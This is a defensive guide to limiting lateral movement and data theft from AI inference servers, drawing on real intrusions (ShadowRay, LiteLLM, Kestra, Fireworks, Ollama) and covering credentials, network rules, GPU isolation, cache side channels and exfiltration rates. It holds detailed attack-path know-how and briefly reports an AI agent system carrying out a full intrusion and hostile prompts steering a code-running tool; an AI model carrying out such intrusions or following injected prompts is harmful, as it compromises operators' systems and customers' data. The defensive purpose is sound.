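It makes sense to map a whole Ray cluster as a single point, because defenders should assume that an intruder on one of its machines controls all of them. According to Ray's security guide, Ray can run several jobs in one cluster but does not isolate them from each other, and it has no access controls for the developers who use it.

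### The dispute over Ray's design

The flaw behind both campaigns, CVE-2023-48022, has no fixed version because Ray's maintainers don't accept that it is a flaw. Ray is designed to run code that clients send. In their guide, the maintainers tell operators that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster", and that workloads that need to be kept apart should run in separate clusters.

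Anyscale, the company behind Ray, has held this view from the start. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) described the issues in five newly published reports as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, though the company had already fixed four of them. GitLab's advisory entry records Anyscale's position that the remaining report is irrelevant because the documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks.

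Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that users often ignore this advice. They argue that a disputed flaw is in some ways worse than an ordinary one, because there is no patch, so even a fully updated cluster can be open to attack. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, but its count of exposed servers supports the point. The maintainers are right that a framework for running arbitrary code can't refuse to run it, but that doesn't explain why it should accept code from strangers by default.

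Anyscale has since moved much closer to Oligo's view. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledged that open-source Ray had never enforced authentication on its dashboard or programming interfaces, and called this a missing layer. Version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication, which requires clients and machines to present a shared secret, but it was off by default.

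That default led to a second dispute. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated it as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The CVE was later withdrawn because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the report didn't describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked that entry as disputed in August 2026.

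According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns token authentication on by default for clusters on a single machine, with some exceptions, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Operators can still turn it off, so it is worth checking the running configuration as well as the version.

A token would have kept the ShadowRay attackers from submitting their first job, unless they had stolen it. It does much less to stop an intruder from moving between machines inside a cluster. According to Ray's development documentation, every machine and client holds the same token, which never expires and is stored in a plain text file by default. An intruder on one worker can probably read it and submit jobs to the others, as can someone who steals a laptop with a copy.

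Isolation therefore still has to come from outside the Ray cluster, though platforms increasingly supply it. Anyscale says recent versions of KubeRay, the software for running Ray on Kubernetes, can manage network rules and encrypted connections between machines. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically applies network isolation to every Ray cluster a customer creates.

### Shared storage and hosts

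An attacker can sometimes move between two programs on the same machine even if the programs never exchange messages. In Microsoft's third intrusion, Kestra, which runs workflows (sequences of automated tasks), was running in a container. The operator had given that container access to the Docker socket, the control interface for all the containers on the machine.

Microsoft observed a Kestra worker starting two command sessions in quick succession. In the second, the attacker used the socket to list the other containers and read their startup settings, which can include cloud keys and database passwords. A later task collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage.

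This didn't require a flaw in the other containers. Someone who controls the Docker socket can usually also start a new container with access to the host's files. If the socket is visible from inside a container, the operator should draw an arrow from that container to the host and treat everything on the host as reached.

Microsoft gives two accounts of how the attacker got in. In the case study, it says with high confidence that the attacker probably exploited CVE-2026-49869, which lets an outsider bypass Kestra's login. In the summary of the three cases, it says only that the attacker probably came through the exposed Kestra interface, and mentions the CVE as relevant background. The summary's version is safer to rely on because Microsoft doesn't describe seeing the exploit.

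Shared storage creates similar links between machines. On one server in the ShadowRay campaign, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a network drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets, which they describe as everything the company had done for several years. The drive was probably connected for only one or two of its folders.

The operator should find out who reads from each drive or storage bucket that the inference server can write to. The operator should do the same for any shared KV cache, because a server that accepts cached data from its neighbors is safe only if none of them is compromised.

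### Open internal network paths

Some services, such as the unpatched LMCache server and the links between vLLM's workers, trust anyone who can connect to them. An intruder needs only a network route to such a service, so every machine with that route gets an arrow to it.

Before Ray had authentication tokens, Google Cloud wrote that a request that reaches the cluster's head machine can run any code there. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, says that every host and service inside the network boundary around Ray is in effect authorized to submit work. That includes the monitoring server and any forgotten test application.

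Developers' laptops may be inside the boundary too. CVE-2025-62593, which Ray version 2.52.0 fixed, let a malicious web page send jobs to Ray through the browser of a developer who visited it. Ray tried to reject browser requests by checking the label browsers use to identify themselves, but a page could change that label in Firefox and Safari. A second trick made the browser treat the attacker's page and the local Ray service as the same site. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that attackers could use the flaw against other Ray installations on a neighboring network. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

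After mapping what the server can reach, the operator can do the same for a developer's laptop and check whether its map includes the inference server. If it does, an attacker could also reach the server by compromising the laptop through its browser or email.

On a network without internal barriers, a map with an arrow for every possible connection soon becomes unmanageable. If each of 50 machines can connect to all the others, the map needs 50 × 49 = 2,450 arrows. It is easier to draw the network itself as one point, with an arrow from each machine to the network and one from the network to each service that accepts connections without a credential. A service that requires a credential gets an arrow from the network only once the intruder could have found that credential somewhere on the map.

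### How far attackers have gone

An arrow shows that an attacker could move, but in these cases the attackers often didn't. Many of them wanted to mine cryptocurrency, and the machines they had captured already supplied the processors and electricity for that. Microsoft found mining software in the LiteLLM and Kestra intrusions, though not in the RAGFlow one. In ShadowRay 2.0, mining was the main source of income, and the attackers rose to first place among more than 100 miners in one pool.

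The LiteLLM attacker logged in to the gateway's database, and the ShadowRay attackers spread from one machine to whole clusters. The ShadowRay attackers also copied credentials that gave full control of a company's production database, but Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report anyone using them to log in. Microsoft doesn't describe anyone using the stolen provider keys either.

Accounts of the same campaign can differ on whether attackers stole data or only had access to it. Wiz's summary of ShadowRay 2.0 says that the attackers took source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that the attackers had access to these and could have stolen them, and their wording is the better guide because they did the original investigation.

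On October 6, 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, the intruders took customers' secrets and billing information. Later that month, in a separate incident, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider.

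One of the customers was Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the breach at Cursor to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the key opened a storage bucket with records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, and some of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache of Cursor's marketplace.

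That bucket had outgoing arrows because its records contained information an attacker could use to reach other systems. Most maps would have shown it as a dead end, since it only stored records. Records from AI agents are particularly likely to contain such information, because agents read configuration files and run commands, and the logs keep the file contents and command output.

An attacker reached Uber's data by a shorter path, using valid credentials belonging to its vendor Fireworks to read driver's license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks. According to David, Uber's alerts never went off. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counts about 7,870 people in notices from three states but gives no overall total.

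Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference product, so the known attack path runs through the company's other systems, and the incident should not be called an inference server compromise. That distinction made little difference to Cursor and Uber. A customer's map should show each vendor as a point, with an arrow for every key or account the vendor holds.

Stolen access to models has also become valuable in itself. Fireworks attributes the attacks to a group that sells such access, a business known as LLMjacking. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that cloud charges from these attacks have reached $1 million at some organizations. An attacker who sells model access has a direct reason to move from a gateway to its provider accounts, a reason that a cryptocurrency miner may not have.

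Attackers are also automating the search. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. In November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) reported in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* that successful attacks of this kind had grown very rapidly over a few weeks. They work for Wiz, which sells cloud security. Still, an agent can try every credential it finds with little effort, so operators shouldn't count on attackers giving up after the first step or two.

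### Counting to 20

Suppose the shop with the support assistant maps its inference server and finds four outgoing arrows. The server can write to the storage that holds the company's models. It has the password to the gateway's database, because someone once gave both programs the same configuration file. Its service account can send commands to the cluster interface. It also sends its logs to a log store, using a key that can also read them.

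The company then follows the arrows from each of these. Three other model servers load their models from the same storage. The database holds keys to accounts with five model providers. The service account can use the cluster interface to change eight other workloads, including the program that prints shipping labels.

| The server reaches | What an intruder could do there | Which leads to | Systems in total |
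|---|---|---|---|
| Model storage | Replace models | 3 other model servers | 4 |
| Gateway database | Copy provider keys | 5 provider accounts | 6 |
| Cluster interface | Change or start programs | 8 other workloads | 9 |
| Log store | Read stored prompts | Nothing found so far | 1 |

The blast radius is 4 + 6 + 9 + 1 = 20 systems, not counting the compromised server. This total assumes the three model servers are not among the eight workloads; otherwise, they would be counted twice.

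The total is accurate only if the search found every arrow. The company may have looked through its log store too quickly and missed, for example, an old entry containing a working password for the accounting system. In that case, the total becomes 21, plus anything the accounting system can reach.

The number of systems is also a poor measure of the harm. The log store adds one system, but it may contain every complaint, address and order history customers have sent the assistant. The company should note next to each point what it would lose there, so that one store of customer data doesn't look less important than eight small internal tools.

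Finally, the company needs to look for second routes to the same system. Suppose the service account can also read the passwords stored in the cluster, including the gateway's database password. That adds an arrow from the cluster interface to the database. The total stays at 20 because the database was already on the list. If the company then deletes the password only from the inference server, the total is still 20, because an intruder can get the same password through the cluster.

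## Restricting movement with credentials, network rules and isolation

The shop can cut the number of systems its inference server can reach from 20 to 3 just by changing what the server's credentials permit. Network rules and isolation then make it harder for an intruder to get around those limits.

### Credentials

Each inference server should have its own service account. In Kubernetes, a program that doesn't name an account gets the default one for its namespace, which is a section of the cluster. If someone later gives the default account an extra permission for one program, every other program using that account gains it too. An operator can spot this by listing the cluster's programs by account and looking for unrelated ones that share an account.

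Most inference servers have no reason to call the Kubernetes API, but Kubernetes puts a token for it in every container unless the operator turns this off. BestHub's *Securing Ray Clusters on Alibaba Cloud ACK* recommends turning it off for any Ray cluster that doesn't use Kubernetes resources, and the same reasoning applies to a single engine. A Ray cluster that adds its own workers is an exception, because its autoscaler needs the API. Operators sometimes turn the token off for the service account but miss a setting in the workload that turns it back on. Checking the running container for the token file catches this mistake.

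When the shop removes the token, an intruder can no longer reach the cluster interface or the eight workloads behind it, which cuts the number of reachable systems from 20 to 11. This also closes the second route to the gateway's database password, which ran through the cluster. The shop should also remove the account's permissions, in case an intruder has already copied the token.

Next, the shop can make the server's access to model storage read-only, since a server has to read its models but rarely needs to write to storage. An intruder can then no longer plant a model for the three other model servers to load, so 11 − 3 = 8 systems remain. A common mistake is to make the storage folder read-only inside the container while a cloud credential in the same container still permits writing. The operator can check for this by trying to upload a harmless file with the server's own credential.

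Write access to model storage matters because some model files contain programs. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, the security guide for Triton, warns that Triton has no sandbox for model or backend code, which runs with whatever file access, credentials and network access the Triton process has. By default, Triton loads models only when it starts. If an operator sets it to check the storage for changes, anyone who can write to that storage can change the models on a running server.

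vLLM's cache folders need the same care. To start faster, the engine saves compiled code and other files, and it later loads them without checking their integrity. vLLM warns that some of these formats can run code, so anyone who can write to the folder may be able to take over the server. If the shop's four model servers share one cache folder, the three that just left the map are back on it.

The container's own files can be read-only too. *Security Considerations* for Intel's OpenVINO model server gives a launch example with an ordinary user account, a read-only file system and a separate temporary folder. This setup would have stopped the RAGFlow attacker from altering the application's startup files to keep access.

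Keys to model providers should stay out of environment variables, where the LiteLLM attacker found them. Microsoft recommends a managed secret store, a service that provides credentials to approved programs. Someone who controls the gateway can still request the key just as the gateway does, but each request leaves a record, and the operator can cut off access in one place.

When vLLM runs across several machines with Ray, it copies nearly every environment variable from the main process to every worker, so a storage key meant only for the front end reaches every GPU machine. Operators can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, but any secret they forget to list will still be copied. Keeping secrets out of the main process's environment is safer. To check whether secrets have been copied, operators only need to list the variable names on one worker, not their values.

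Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. If a storage credential expires after an hour, a criminal who buys it the next day can't use it. An intruder who is still on the server can collect the next one, so short lifetimes help mostly after the operator has removed the intruder. They don't help at all if a permanent key that can issue new credentials is stored on the same machine. An operator can look for such a key by searching the server for credentials older than the stated lifetime and testing whether they still work.

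The company still has to restrict access to the gateway's database. Suppose a billing script on the inference server uses the database password to record how many tokens each team consumes. Deleting the password from the server would take both the database and the provider accounts off the map, but it would also break the script. The company instead creates a separate database user that can only add rows to the usage table, and changes the old password. The server can no longer read the table of provider keys, so the five provider accounts come off the map and 8 − 5 = 3 systems remain.

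The usual mistake is to add the new user to an existing group that can read everything. The company should check for this by logging in as the new user and trying to open the key table, which the database should refuse.

### Network rules

Removing credentials doesn't protect services that don't require authentication, such as those vLLM's workers use to communicate with each other. By default, Kubernetes lets every container connect to every other, so the operator should block all traffic to and from the inference server except what it needs.

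The shop needs two incoming exceptions, for the gateway and the monitoring system, and four outgoing ones, for model storage, the database, the log store and the name service that turns domain names into addresses. vLLM provides its metrics on the same port as its API, so a port-based rule that lets the monitoring system reach the metrics also lets it reach the API. A reverse proxy can allow access to the metrics alone, because it filters by path.

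vLLM can also open another port for gRPC, a protocol that programs use to call each other. This interface has no authentication or encryption, and anyone who can reach it can pause the engine or, in some configurations, change the weights. It is off by default. An operator who turns it on and then protects only the web port has left a second way in.

Kubernetes accepts a network policy even when the cluster's networking software can't enforce it, so the policy appears in listings but blocks nothing. The permissions in separate policies also add together, so a broad exception written for another purpose can allow connections that a stricter policy leaves out. An operator can detect either problem by trying a connection that should fail, such as one from an unrelated container to a worker port, and checking whether it succeeds.

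For outgoing traffic, Microsoft recommends allowing only necessary destinations, blocking direct connections to IP addresses and unusual ports, and sending the rest through a proxy that filters by domain name. The proxy is useful because standard Kubernetes policies recognize addresses but not domain names. The block has to be in the network rather than in the container. In the LiteLLM intrusion, the attacker's program tried three different tools for sending data, so removing one or two from the container wouldn't have stopped it. The attackers also hid data in domain name lookups, which are easy to overlook because almost every server needs them. Operators can add limits on how much data may leave.

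The cloud metadata service, which issues cloud credentials, needs its own rule. In vLLM, the operator can list the sites the engine may fetch images and videos from. The operator should also stop the engine from following redirects, because a permitted site could redirect it to an internal address.

These settings apply only to vLLM's own downloads. An intruder who can run programs in the container can send requests without vLLM, so the network also has to block the metadata address. If a plain request to that address from inside the container gets an answer, the address isn't blocked. On some managed clusters, the server gets its own storage credentials through the same address, and a complete block would cut it off from its models. On those clusters, the operator should instead limit which identity the service gives the container and what that identity can do.

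Tools that run code need the same restrictions. vLLM offers a demonstration tool that lets a model write and run Python in a Docker container. The container has no network isolation by default, so it may be able to reach the metadata service and the workers' internal ports. An attacker could use a hostile prompt to influence the code the model writes, without breaking into the server.

Operators should encrypt and authenticate traffic between workers. vLLM can't encrypt this traffic itself, so its developers suggest IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines at the network level, or mutual TLS, in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. A small helper program next to each worker can handle the certificates. Triton has built-in mutual TLS for gRPC requests, but it is off by default, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on when no gateway or proxy protects the server. Red Hat's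 OpenShift AI 3.0 automates the certificates for Ray clusters.

A common mistake is to use ordinary TLS, in which only the server proves its identity. This encrypts the traffic but still lets anyone connect. Some networking software also accepts unencrypted connections during a migration, and operators forget to end it. In both cases, a test connection without a client certificate succeeds when it should fail.

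Ray's authentication token doesn't replace encryption, because Ray sends it as readable text over unencrypted connections. According to Ray, a worker can join a protected cluster only if it has the right token file and the operator has turned on token mode for that worker, even if it runs on the same machine as the head process. An operator in a hurry who misses the second step may turn authentication off to get the cluster working. Ray logs a warning whenever a cluster's head starts without authentication, so operators can search the logs for that warning.

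### Why a container is a weak sole boundary

Programs in ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A container that uses a GPU also depends on the host's GPU driver and on software that connects the container to it. For NVIDIA GPUs, this software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In 2025, a flaw in the toolkit let programs in a container take control of the host.

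Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the cause of this flaw, CVE-2025-23266. Whenever a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program on the host with full administrative rights. The helper inherited environment variables from the container image, the package of files and settings used to start the container. Some of these variables determine what extra code a program loads, and the helper looked for that code in the container's files. Whoever built the image could therefore run code on the host with those same rights.

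The flaw has a severity score of 9.0. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's bulletin, lists the fixed versions as 1.17.8 for the toolkit and 25.3.1 for the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but NVIDIA's bulletin is the better authority on NVIDIA's fix. Anyone who can't upgrade can turn off the helper, which makes containers compatible with different versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software.

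The toolkit runs on the host, so rebuilding or scanning container images doesn't fix or reveal the flaw. The operator has to check the toolkit's version on every GPU machine. Wiz advises starting with machines that run public or untrusted images, whether or not they are exposed to the internet, since the attack arrives inside the image.

An intruder in a container that is already running can't use this flaw directly, because the helper has finished its work. The intruder needs to get a malicious image started. The shop's old cluster token would have made that easy, since it allowed its holder to start new programs. By removing the token, the company also cut off the simplest route to this escape.

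Wiz concludes that operators shouldn't rely on containers alone to separate customers and should add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. CVE-2024-0132, which Wiz had disclosed only a year earlier, supports this advice because it also allowed a full host takeover through the same toolkit.

The shop's total of 3 holds only if the intruder stays inside the container. If two of the other model servers run on the same host, an intruder who escapes can again reach the host, both servers, and everything reachable from them.

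### Four ways to isolate a server

| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost | Use with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Direct access to other programs' files and processes | Flaws in the host's kernel, GPU driver and container software | Almost none | Works widely |
| Sandboxed container | Most attacks on the host's kernel | Flaws in GPU driver functions that the sandbox passes through | Probably small, but poorly measured | Selected GPUs and drivers |
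| Small virtual machine | Most attacks on the host's kernel and GPU driver | Flaws in the virtualization software or the hardware | A few percent on one GPU, sometimes more | One machine per GPU or group of GPUs |
| Dedicated host | Attacks on other programs on the same machine, if there are none | Anything reachable by network or credential | Idle GPUs | Full speed |

Ordinary containers are worth tightening even when they run inside stronger isolation. NVIDIA's ready-made Triton images include a user account without administrative rights, but the operator has to select it when starting the container. Otherwise, Triton runs as root, as the process list will show. Microsoft also suggests preventing programs from running from temporary folders, where the LiteLLM attacker put downloaded programs. Some engines compile code at startup and may need such a folder, so the operator should test this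 restriction first.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts its own software between the container and the host's kernel. When a program in the container asks the operating system to do something, gVisor handles the request itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. GPU requests work differently. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it checks each one against a list of supported operations and passes it on to the host's NVIDIA driver. A flaw in one of those operations is still open to an attacker, so the documentation tells users to keep the driver up to date with or without gVisor. The toolkit needs its patches too, because its helper runs on the host and not in the sandbox.

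gVisor works only with certain GPUs and exact driver versions, and its GPU support may not work on Kubernetes clusters outside Google's own service. It also doesn't expose the device files that control hardware slices of a GPU. The documentation calls the overhead "negligible" but gives no figure.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each group of containers and lets operators keep their usual Kubernetes tools. Passthrough gives the virtual machine direct control of a GPU, but it requires suitable hardware. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* describes a component that assigns all the GPUs on a physical machine to passthrough, so an operator would normally set aside whole machines for this purpose rather than also run ordinary GPU containers on them. Other small virtual machines may not work with GPUs. Northflank, which sells an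 alternative to Firecracker, says in *GPU sandboxes* that Firecracker, which many sandbox services use, doesn't support GPU passthrough.

Operators who set up gVisor or Kata for stronger isolation can make the mistake of letting GPU workloads that fail to start there run in ordinary containers instead. A program inside gVisor or Kata doesn't see the host's kernel, so if the kernel version inside the container is identical to the host's, the isolation probably isn't on.

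Two measurements suggest that virtual machines add little overhead for a model that fits on one GPU. OpenNebula, which makes virtualization software, ran three models on vLLM and found that throughput stayed within 4% of that on a machine without virtualization. *Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance* (Pan, 2026) found in preliminary tests on A100 GPUs that users waited 1.9% to 18.2% longer for the first token, depending on the model and the load. The speed of generation after that hardly changed.

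Combining results across two GPUs, however, ran at 14 GB/s without virtualization but only 1.2 GB/s in the virtual machine, which had no direct path between them. The loss may come from the setup rather than virtualization itself. Superuser, the OpenInfra Foundation's magazine, describes how Kata can reproduce the host's hardware layout inside the virtual machine to keep the fast paths, but it gives no comparable measurement. An operator who plans to split a model across GPUs should measure the transfer speed before committing to this design.

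If an inference server has a dedicated host, an attacker who compromises it finds no other workloads on that machine to attack. But if the model needs two GPUs and the host has eight, six sit idle. Operators sometimes configure Kubernetes to place the inference server on a certain machine without configuring it to keep other workloads off, so unrelated containers can still run there. A dedicated host also gives little protection if the same administrator password works on all the other hosts.

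Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host, for example when a company doesn't trust its cloud provider. It doesn't confine an intruder who has taken over the inference server inside the virtual machine, so it shouldn't count as a fifth option here.

It also slows inference more. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one GPU and found that throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential throughput. Those figures are more useful to a buyer because they show how much extra capacity would restore the original throughput. The wait for the first token grew by 21.8% and 27.8%, but requests in that test arrived several times faster than the server could finish them, so most of the wait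 was spent in a queue.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic. The choice of inference engine may also matter. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, reports that NVIDIA has optimized SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, but not vLLM, for this mode.

### Where speed depends on trust

Strict separation can conflict with how inference engines get their speed. When several GPUs share the work of each layer of a model, they must repeatedly combine their results while producing an answer, which requires very fast links such as NVLink or InfiniBand (Red Hat, 2025). Data on these links often bypasses the operating system's networking software, so ordinary firewall rules and TLS helpers don't apply to it. An operator who has encrypted the workers' normal network traffic may still be sending the model's intermediate results unencrypted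 over the fast link.

Workers on one machine also exchange data through shared memory. The default allowance for a container is too small for vLLM, so operators commonly give the container access to the host's shared memory. Giving the container a larger private area solves the same problem without exposing the host's shared memory. The container's settings show which option the operator chose.

Shared caches create leaks between users even when nobody has broken in. If one customer's prompt begins with text that vLLM has already processed for another, vLLM reuses the earlier work and answers sooner. An attacker can therefore test a guess about the start of somebody else's prompt by sending it and timing the reply. According to vLLM's documentation, research has shown that this works almost perfectly with as few as eight matching tokens.

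vLLM's remedy is a cache salt, a secret value that the application adds to each request. Only requests with the same salt share cached text. The shop could use a different random salt for each customer, but then the engine would have to process the shop's long standard instructions again for everyone. A single salt for the support assistant would keep other departments out and preserve most of the speed, at the price of leaving customers able to probe each other's prompts. A common mistake is to use a customer's name or account number, which an attacker can guess. Another is to forget the salt in one application, whose requests then share cached text with all other unsalted ones. Logging whether each request has a salt, but not its value, reveals the second mistake.

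Images have a similar problem. To save time, an application can label an image with an identifier of its own choosing, and vLLM will then identify the image by that label rather than by its contents. If two customers' photos are both labeled "photo1", the second customer gets an answer about the first customer's photo. Applications can prevent this by using random labels or omitting the label.

Researchers are also trying to separate users inside the engine. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that tracks how each user's data moves through the GPU and encrypts some of it. In tests on an A800 GPU, this lowered throughput by up to 2.3% in one serving system and 4.1% in another based on vLLM. The slowdown is small enough to make the approach attractive, but it is still a research prototype.

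Operators can also share one GPU between programs. The simplest method is to let the programs take turns, but this doesn't enforce separate memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into slices, each with its own memory and processors. The test suite *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) includes checks for memory leaks between tenants and for errors that spread from one tenant to another.

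Even these slices can leak information. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses data in the processor's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. They found that all the slices share these counters and the driver that moves the data, so a spy in one slice can time how long its own data takes to move and infer what a neighbor is doing. The spy could identify which language model was running with around 90% accuracy and estimate prompt length to within 4.6 tokens on average, but couldn't read the text.

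Two cooperating programs in different slices could also use the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second without a network connection. At that speed, sending the 810 GB of weights in vLLM's example would take about 24 years, but sending a stolen password would take a fraction of a second.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require sharing that connection. NVIDIA's position seems reasonable for a company that runs only its own models, but a provider that rents slices of a GPU to competing customers has more reason to give each of them a whole one.

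### One boundary around a group of workers

If separating the workers would slow them down too much, the operator should treat them as one system and put a single boundary around all of them. vLLM's developers, for example, regard an entire Ray cluster as one trust domain.

The operator lists every machine that exchanges messages with the workers without proving its identity, including any shared cache server, and puts these machines on a separate network. Requests enter through one proxy, and outgoing connections go only to named services. For Ray clusters, Red Hat also puts the dashboard behind the platform's own login.

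An intruder on any worker can probably use all of the group's credentials, so a key that would be too dangerous to keep on the least protected worker shouldn't be anywhere inside the boundary.

A cluster should be no larger than necessary, which is why Ray's security guide recommends separate clusters. Suppose the shop runs its refund assistant on four machines and an experiment on two. An intruder who gets in through the experiment controls all six machines if they share a cluster, but only two if the assistant and the experiment have separate clusters.

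Operators often weaken the network boundary around a group of workers by allowing traffic from the whole namespace instead of only from the listed workers. An unrelated container in that namespace can then connect to a worker's internal port. Developers also like to have a notebook, an interactive tool for running code, inside the boundary, and anyone who takes over the notebook gains control of the whole group.

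### What an intruder can do with the remaining three

The shop's server can still reach model storage, the gateway's database and the log store. An intruder on the server can copy every model in storage that the server's credential can read. The company could reduce this exposure by limiting the credential to the one model the server runs.

The intruder can only add usage records to the database, but if the gateway counts these records toward a team's budget, enough false ones would make it reject that team's requests.

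The log store is the worst of the three because the server's key can read as well as write. An intruder can collect old prompts and search them for passwords to other systems. The server only needs to add entries, so the company should replace the key with a write-only one. The total would still be 3 because the intruder could write false entries, but they couldn't read the stored prompts.

The intruder still controls the inference server, so they can read the prompts that pass through it and alter its answers without bypassing the credential restrictions, network rules or isolation.

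## Keeping prompts, outputs and model weights from being copied out

An intruder who wants to steal data from an inference server has to read it and then get it past the network boundary. The operator can make this harder by keeping less data on the server, encrypting it, or limiting how much can leave and where it can go. Which of these helps most depends on the data being stolen, because a large model is about ten billion times the size of a password.

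### What there is to steal

The table lists what an intruder could copy from the shop's server, with the most urgent item first.

| Item | Typical size | How long it lasts | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Under 10 KB | Until they expire or someone revokes them | Access to other systems |
| Logs | 8 GB per million prompts | As long as the company keeps them | Old prompts and answers from every customer |
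| Live prompts and outputs | About 8 KB each | Seconds to minutes | Whatever customers send while the thief is there |
| KV cache | Up to 800 MB for one such prompt | Minutes on the GPU, longer on a disk | The same text, after some work |
| Adapters | Tens to hundreds of MB | Until the next training run | What the model learned from the company's own data |
| Full weights | Up to 1 TB or more | Until a better model replaces them | The model itself |

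Protecting logs takes priority over protecting live prompts because an intruder who stays for a day can capture only that day's prompts but can copy logs that may go back a year.

The KV cache is much larger than the text it is computed from. *Here is a GIFT* reports about 400 KB per token for OPT-13B, an older open model. At that rate, an 8 KB prompt of roughly 2,000 tokens has an 800 MB cache, 100,000 times the size of the text. Newer models often need much less, but an attacker who can read both the text and the cache will still take the text. The cache matters more on a separate cache server or disk, where it may be the only copy of the prompt the attacker can reach.

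An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model for one task. If the shop uses a model that anyone can download, a thief gains nothing by copying the full weights. But if the shop trained its adapter on old complaints, the adapter exists nowhere else and could reveal details about customers. For an AI developer whose product is the model, the full weights belong at or near the top of the list of what to protect.

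### How Ollama leaked its memory

An attacker can sometimes copy a server's memory without taking over the server. A flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, allowed this with three requests and no password, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from Cyera, the security company that found the flaw.

The flaw was in Ollama's quantization code, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. An attacker could upload a model file with a declared size far larger than the data it contained, then ask Ollama to create a smaller model from it. Ollama didn't check the declared size against the real one, so it read past the end of the file's data and copied whatever was next to it in memory into the new model file. The attacker could then use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send that file to an outside server.

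Cyera says an attacker could steal the conversation history of all users. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the leaked memory "may include" other users' conversations, API keys and environment variables. MITRE's wording is safer because what leaks depends on what is in the neighboring memory.

Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw. It checks that the declared position and size of the data fit inside the file, then checks the length again just before the conversion. The fix was public on February 25, 2026, but the CVE record, which many scanners rely on, didn't appear until 68 days later, on May 4. The US agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when the CVE was published.

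Cyera and MITRE disagree about Ollama's default settings. Cyera says that Ollama listens on every network interface, and counts about 300,000 Ollama servers on the internet. MITRE says that it listens only on the local machine by default, but that many operators change this with a documented setting. Either way, operators need to check which interfaces each copy is listening on.

MITRE suggests that operators who can't upgrade yet restrict outgoing connections and require authentication for creating and publishing models. With outgoing connections blocked, Ollama would still copy its memory into a file, but it couldn't send the file to the attacker. Cyera advises replacing every key on a server that was reachable from the internet.

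### How much a rate limit helps

A model with a trillion one-byte parameters has 1 TB of weights. A 10 Gbit/s connection carries 1.25 GB per second, so a thief could copy the weights in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic to 1 MB per second, the same theft takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A million prompts of 8 KB each total only 8 GB. Copying them out at the slower rate, 1 MB per second, takes about 2.2 hours.

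| Target | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider key | 100 bytes | Instant | Instant |
| An adapter | 200 MB | 0.16 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| A million prompts | 8 GB | 6.4 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Full weights | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 11.6 days |

A rate limit therefore protects weights far better than prompts. To make stealing a million prompts take 11.6 days too, the company would have to lower the limit by a factor of 125, to 8 KB per second. That would be too slow for the server's legitimate traffic, which would be 200 KB per second if it sent 100 answers of 2 KB every second.

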